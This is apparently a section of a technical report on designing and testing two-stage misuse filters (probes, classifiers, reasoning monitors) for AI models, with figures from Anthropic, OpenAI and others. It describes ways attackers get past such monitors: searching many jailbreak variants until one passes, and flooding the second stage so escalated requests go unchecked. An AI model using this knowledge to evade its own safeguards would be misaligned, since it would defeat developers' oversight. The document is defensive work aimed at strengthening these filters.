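The rule also sends more harmless turns to the second stage. If the gate flags 5.5% of harmless turns at random, the second stage would have to examine 26% of the turns in harmless ten-turn conversations. To bring that share back to 5.5%, the gate could flag only about 1% of turns. The increase is probably smaller in practice, because false alarms tend to cluster in conversations about sensitive subjects. If every false alarm came from a conversation that the gate would have flagged at every turn, the rule would add no turns for the second stage to examine.

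### Which second gate is worth adding?

More classifiers of the same kind add little. In the web-security study, averaging ten training runs of one model still left many confident misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed added a second probe on a different layer of the same model, and it didn't help.

Different training data is also a weak reason to add a second gate, because the developer can usually train the first gate on the same data. Exceptions include a probe too simple to learn every attack and a general-purpose model that already recognises harm without examples of a particular attack. A second gate that reads different input or works differently can catch attacks that the first would miss even with more training. Anthropic's results are the best evidence for this, although nobody has shown that the advantage holds when an attacker targets both classifiers.

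The second gate that would add the least compute to a probe is another probe, but it reads the same activations. A text classifier differs more but has to process all the traffic itself. The gate in Anthropic's first cascade had a third of the second stage's compute. Running a text classifier like that alongside the production probe would raise the system's compute from 3.5 to about 25 on Anthropic's scale, nearly as much as the first cascade used.

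A smaller text classifier might be a reasonable compromise. In the 2025 tests, the best probes performed between text classifiers that used 2% and 9% of the guarded model's compute. If the second stage uses 25%, adding the 2% classifier to the production system would bring its total to about 9. But this classifier was weaker than the probe and would take part of the probe's benign budget. In the bell-curve example, an equally good second gate is worth its share of that budget only if it catches at least a third of the attacks the probe misses, and a weaker gate would have to catch more.

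## How should the escalation threshold be set and the cascade tested?

A developer can set the escalation threshold from a benign budget, which is the share of benign traffic that may be escalated, or from a required recall on known attacks. Fixing either one determines the other. Neither method guarantees recall against attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the developer also has to test the cascade on attacks not used to set the threshold.

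### Starting from the benign budget

To use a benign budget, the developer scores a sample of ordinary traffic and sets the threshold so that the chosen share scores at or above it. With a 5% budget and 10,000 exchanges, the threshold is the 500th-highest score. The sample needs no labels, because misuse is so rare that nearly all the exchanges are harmless.

A sample of this size works well for a 5% budget, since the true escalation rate will usually be between 4.6% and 5.4%. For a budget of 0.1%, the threshold depends on only ten exchanges, and the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

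The sample also has to resemble live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set their single-exchange classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but it refused only 0.038% of production traffic in its first week. A gate with a similar mismatch would leave more than half of its second stage's capacity idle. Their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so a service for researchers might instead escalate more than a general sample predicts. A shadow deployment avoids the problem by measuring the escalation rate on the service's own traffic.

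### Starting from a required recall

A developer who sets the threshold to reach a required recall on red-team attacks, as Anthropic did for its first cascade, may have to escalate much more traffic to gain the last few points of recall. The table shows the results of several threshold rules for the weak gate in the earlier bell-curve model. The last column gives results for a new family of attacks that score 2 points lower than the known ones.

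| Rule for the threshold | Harmless traffic escalated | Known attacks escalated | New family escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign budget of 5.5% | 5.5% | 92% | 27% |
| Recall of 95% on known attacks | 8.8% | 95% | 36% |
| Recall of 99% on known attacks | 25% | 99% | 63% |
| Recall of 99.9% on known attacks | 54% | 99.9% | 86% |

It makes sense to calculate both the threshold that achieves the required recall and the one that uses the full escalation budget. If the required recall takes less second-stage capacity than the budget allows, the developer can use the looser threshold or escalate randomly chosen inputs with the remaining capacity, since leaving it unused doesn't catch any attacks. If it takes more, the developer needs a better first stage or more second-stage capacity. The recall requirement should apply to each family of attacks separately, not to the average.

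### Sweeping the threshold

Before committing to a cascade, a developer can run both stages on the same labelled examples to measure how much computation each threshold would save and how much accuracy it would lose. *WebOverlay* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Google, on a system that finds cookie banners, pop-ups and other overlays in screenshots of web pages. Nobody was trying to fool the system. It put a lightweight object detector in front of a larger vision model, and the test used 2,364 pages, 420 of which had overlays.

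| Pages sent to the second stage | Overlays sent to the second stage |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | 100% |
| 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 74.7% | 86.4% |
| 46.7% | 69.0% |
| 36.4% | 60.2% |

Roughly halving the second stage's traffic discarded almost a third of the overlays. Per million pages, this would save at most $34 of the second stage's $63 cost and discard about 55,000 of the 178,000 overlays. The bottom row uses a threshold of 0.5, which the researchers also used to test the detector on its own. A developer who kept that threshold for the gate would have lost 40% of the overlays.

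The detector was a poor gate because it ranked pages badly. A random page with an overlay scored higher than a random page without one only 70% of the time. Huang and colleagues recommend running the second stage on every page and using the cascade only to limit costs at peak load. Misuse probes rank exchanges much better than this on known attacks, so these percentages don't apply to them. But a misuse gate could do just as badly on an unfamiliar attack, as the n-gram model did in the web-security study.

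### Why recall on old attacks is too high

If a developer sets the threshold to catch 95% of a collection of attacks, recall on that collection is guaranteed to be about 95%. Recall is informative only when measured on attacks that the developer didn't use to choose the threshold. Even then, most of those attacks will come from people who were trying to get past earlier filters and had no reason to look for the new filter's weaknesses.

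Suppose the first stage escalates 98% of a fresh collection of attacks, and an attacker can write new variants that each have an independent 2% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 50 variants passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If one passes, the attacker can reuse it, and first-stage recall against that attacker falls close to zero. The search leaves evidence, because the first stage escalates about 49 of the 50 attempts.

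OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 show a similar contrast. Red-teamers on Gray Swan's platform made 28,367 attempts to get answers about biological weapons and submitted 277 jailbreaks of six kinds. OpenAI reviewed ten examples of each kind, found that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and judged that the other two weren't really harmful. But UK AISI, which knew the monitor's design and content policy and could read its reasoning, found a jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI adds that developing this attack in practice would have set off numerous flags and eventually led to a ban.

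### What OpenAI's recall figures establish

OpenAI published separate figures for its two stages in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. In the table, precision is the share of flags that were correct.

| Stage | What it had to recognise | Test data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Biology-related content | Examples resembling production traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
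| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization content or dual-use help that gives real uplift | Difficult examples that biology experts labelled | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI chose the threshold to give at least 95% recall on biology content, which largely explains the 96%. That result is good evidence that the classifier recognises biology in ordinary conversations, but it doesn't establish how often it does so when someone has tried to disguise the biology.

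The topical classifier's recall and precision also give a rough estimate of how much traffic it escalates. The escalated share equals the share of traffic that concerns biology multiplied by recall and divided by precision, or about 1.3 times the biology share. If 5% of conversations concerned biology, the classifier would escalate about 6.5% of all conversations. This estimate holds only if the test data contained the same proportion of biology as live traffic.

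The monitor's 83.8% recall is harder to interpret. The test examples included borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so recall on plainly worded harmful requests is probably higher. But nobody had adapted those jailbreaks to the new version, so recall against a determined attacker may be lower.

OpenAI measured the 96% and 83.8% figures on different data and for different tasks, so their product, 80%, isn't the recall of the whole filter. Calculating that recall would require both stages' verdicts on the same attacks, including the monitor's verdicts on attacks that the topical classifier let through.

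OpenAI reused the same classifiers for GPT-5, so it repeated the figures in that model's system card without testing again. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a cybersecurity monitor with the same two stages and reports how it performed against red-teamers, but gives no recall for either stage. The 2025 figures don't describe GPT-6 Astra's filter, which has a newer first stage. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists later system cards, including one for GPT-6 Cyber, which may contain newer figures.

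### When the second stage is full

A benign budget no longer limits the second stage's work if someone floods the filter with harmless exchanges that look suspicious, like some of the requests in the web-security study. If the second stage can examine C exchanges a second and the first stage escalates a share e, the second stage reaches capacity when the filter receives C/e exchanges a second. With C at 10 and e at 5%, that is 200 a second. If the first stage escalates everything the sender writes, the sender can fill the second stage with only 10 a second.

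If ordinary users send 150 exchanges a second, they already take up 7.5 of the 10 places, so the sender needs only 2.5 suspicious-looking exchanges a second to fill the rest.

Suppose the sender manages 20 a second. The first stage then escalates 27.5 a second, and 17.5 of those (64%) exceed the second stage's capacity. The developer can handle this overflow in three basic ways.

| Policy for overflow | Effect on misuse | Effect on ordinary users |
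|---|---|---|
| Let it through | 64% of escalated attacks get no second check | None |
| Refuse it | No escalated attack gets through unchecked | The system refuses an extra 3.2% of their exchanges |
| Delay it | No escalated attack gets through unchecked | After a minute, a newly escalated exchange waits 105 seconds |

Letting overflow through lets attackers disable most of the second stage. With the recalls of 0.98 and 0.95 used earlier, the cascade's recall would fall from about 93% to 34%, and a larger flood would lower it further. Refusing overflow protects against misuse but allows attackers to disrupt the service, mainly for people who ask about sensitive subjects. Delaying overflow works well for short bursts, but after ten minutes of flooding the wait would be over 17 minutes, and few users would stay for the answer.

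A fourth policy would be to send overflow to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, introduced to reduce risk, in which monitors for GPT-5.3-Codex send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber tasks. Harmless users would get a weaker answer instead of a refusal, and an attacker would gain only what the weaker model can do. The developer would first have to decide that the weaker model is safe enough to answer without a second-stage check.

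Rate limits reduce the flood of escalations. If each account can have only one exchange escalated every ten seconds, a sender needs 25 accounts to fill the 2.5 spare places per second and 200 accounts to have 20 exchanges escalated per second. The second stage can also take one exchange from each waiting account in turn, so that a heavy sender mostly waits behind their own traffic.

Account limits work less well when one business customer serves thousands of people through a single account. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a field that lets such customers identify which end user sent each request. OpenAI may withhold answers from flagged users until its monitor has finished. Attackers can also use a limit on escalations to work out which of their exchanges the first stage escalated. Varying the limit slightly would make this harder.

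For filters against severe harms, the safest default is to delay overflow briefly and then refuse it, with account limits to keep refusals rare. Letting overflow through is reasonable only if a single missed exchange would do little damage.

### Testing each stage and the whole

A test of the cascade should run the second stage on every attack, including those the first stage lets through. Suppose a test of 1,000 attacks gives these results.

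| | Second stage flags | Second stage misses |
|---|---|---|
| First stage escalates | 880 | 40 |
| First stage passes | 60 | 20 |

The first stage has a recall of 92%, the second stage 94%, and the cascade 88%. When run on the 80 attacks that the first stage misses, the second stage catches 75%.

Each kind of miss calls for a different change:

- The 60 attacks that only the first stage misses are the price of the cascade. A lower threshold, retraining, another gate or random escalation could recover some of them.
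- The 40 that only the second stage misses call for a better second stage or a less strict blocking threshold.
- The 20 that both miss would get through even if the first stage escalated everything. The developer needs a different kind of classifier or better refusals from the guarded model.

If the system combines the two scores, as Anthropic's does, the tester should also record the final verdict. The tester should then repeat the test through the live service. If recall is lower there, the likely cause is a software or configuration fault, which changing the threshold won't fix.

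When a filter checks the answer as the model writes it, the timing of the block also matters. Anthropic's test on a fixed collection counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, which Cunningham and colleagues note may understate the attackers' success. If users receive harmful text they can use before the block, the developer should hold back more of the answer while the check runs.

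People should label the test exchanges blind, as in an audit. Huang and colleagues first had annotators confirm or correct a model's verdicts, and later had 289 of the pages labelled blind. Twelve labels changed, 11 of which had originally agreed with the model. On the harder pages, most of them very long, the model's F1 score was 88.9% measured against the original labels and 63.6% against the blind ones.

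### Held-out families and repeated runs

The developer should hold out each family of attacks in turn, as in the web-security study, and check whether any test examples also appear in the training data. Splitting the data doesn't always prevent this overlap. Huang and colleagues drew their training and test pages from different parts of a web crawl, yet 5.4% of the test pages were also in the training data.

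If recall drops sharply on one held-out family, adding that family to the training data will usually fix the drop, but it won't help with the next unknown family. A large drop is therefore also a reason to raise the rate of random escalation or add a gate that works differently. The test should also include very long exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with text classifiers, so their comparison can't reveal failures on longer ones.

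Training the first stage several times shows how much its recall depends on chance. In the web-security study, runs that looked equally good on known attacks differed by 31 percentage points on a held-out family. If this happens, the developer can choose the run that does best on held-out attacks, but then needs another unused family for the final test. Repeated runs take little extra compute for probes, because a developer can train many at once on the same activations.

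Testers should also submit the same exchange several times. If the second stage catches an attack 90% of the time and its verdicts are independent, an attacker has a 27% chance of getting through at least once in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten. A developer who finds that verdicts vary can reuse the first verdict for identical requests.

### Testers who know the design

Adaptive testers should know how the cascade works, and some should be able to see each stage's score. They should attack each stage alone as well as the whole system. If they get past the first stage in hours but need weeks for the second, the first stage is the weak point, and improving the second will help little. For every successful attack, the developer should record which stage failed.

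Access makes a large difference to what testers find. OpenAI gave UK AISI its policy text and its monitors' reasoning before releasing ChatGPT agent. Over four rounds of testing and repairs, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven. In 40 hours of separate testing, FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, none of which allowed an attack past every layer.

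Rerunning old attacks after a repair shows only whether the repair stops those attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external red-teaming campaigns. Blocking known attacks is a sensible minimum, but testers also need time to attack the repaired version. If they keep finding new attacks as quickly as before, the developer should change the design instead of patching one attack at a time.

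The test should also cover enforcement. OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic for ChatGPT agent through its normal review process. The process flagged every active red-teamer, and staff banned their accounts. If testers can finish a universal jailbreak before anyone reviews their account, the developer should start reviews after fewer flags.

### How much testing is enough?

Showing that failures are rare requires a large test. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 600,000 queries with no serious vulnerabilities found to show with 95% confidence that red-teamers find fewer than 0.005 per thousand queries. Anthropic's production campaign had 198,000 queries. Even if red-teamers had found no serious vulnerabilities, the upper bound would have been 0.015 per thousand, close to the rate observed for Anthropic's older filters.

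To show that the first stage escalates at least 95% of a family of attacks, a tester needs 59 independent attacks from that family, and the first stage must escalate all of them. Variants of one strategy aren't independent. The 58 harmful jailbreaks that OpenAI's monitor would have blocked seem to put its miss rate below about 5%. But they came from six kinds of attack, and if all the attacks of one kind succeed or fail together, the test is closer to six trials. Blocking six out of six is consistent with a miss rate as high as 39%.

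If the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable rates, the developer should find more kinds of attack to test and meanwhile keep any safeguard the test was meant to justify removing.
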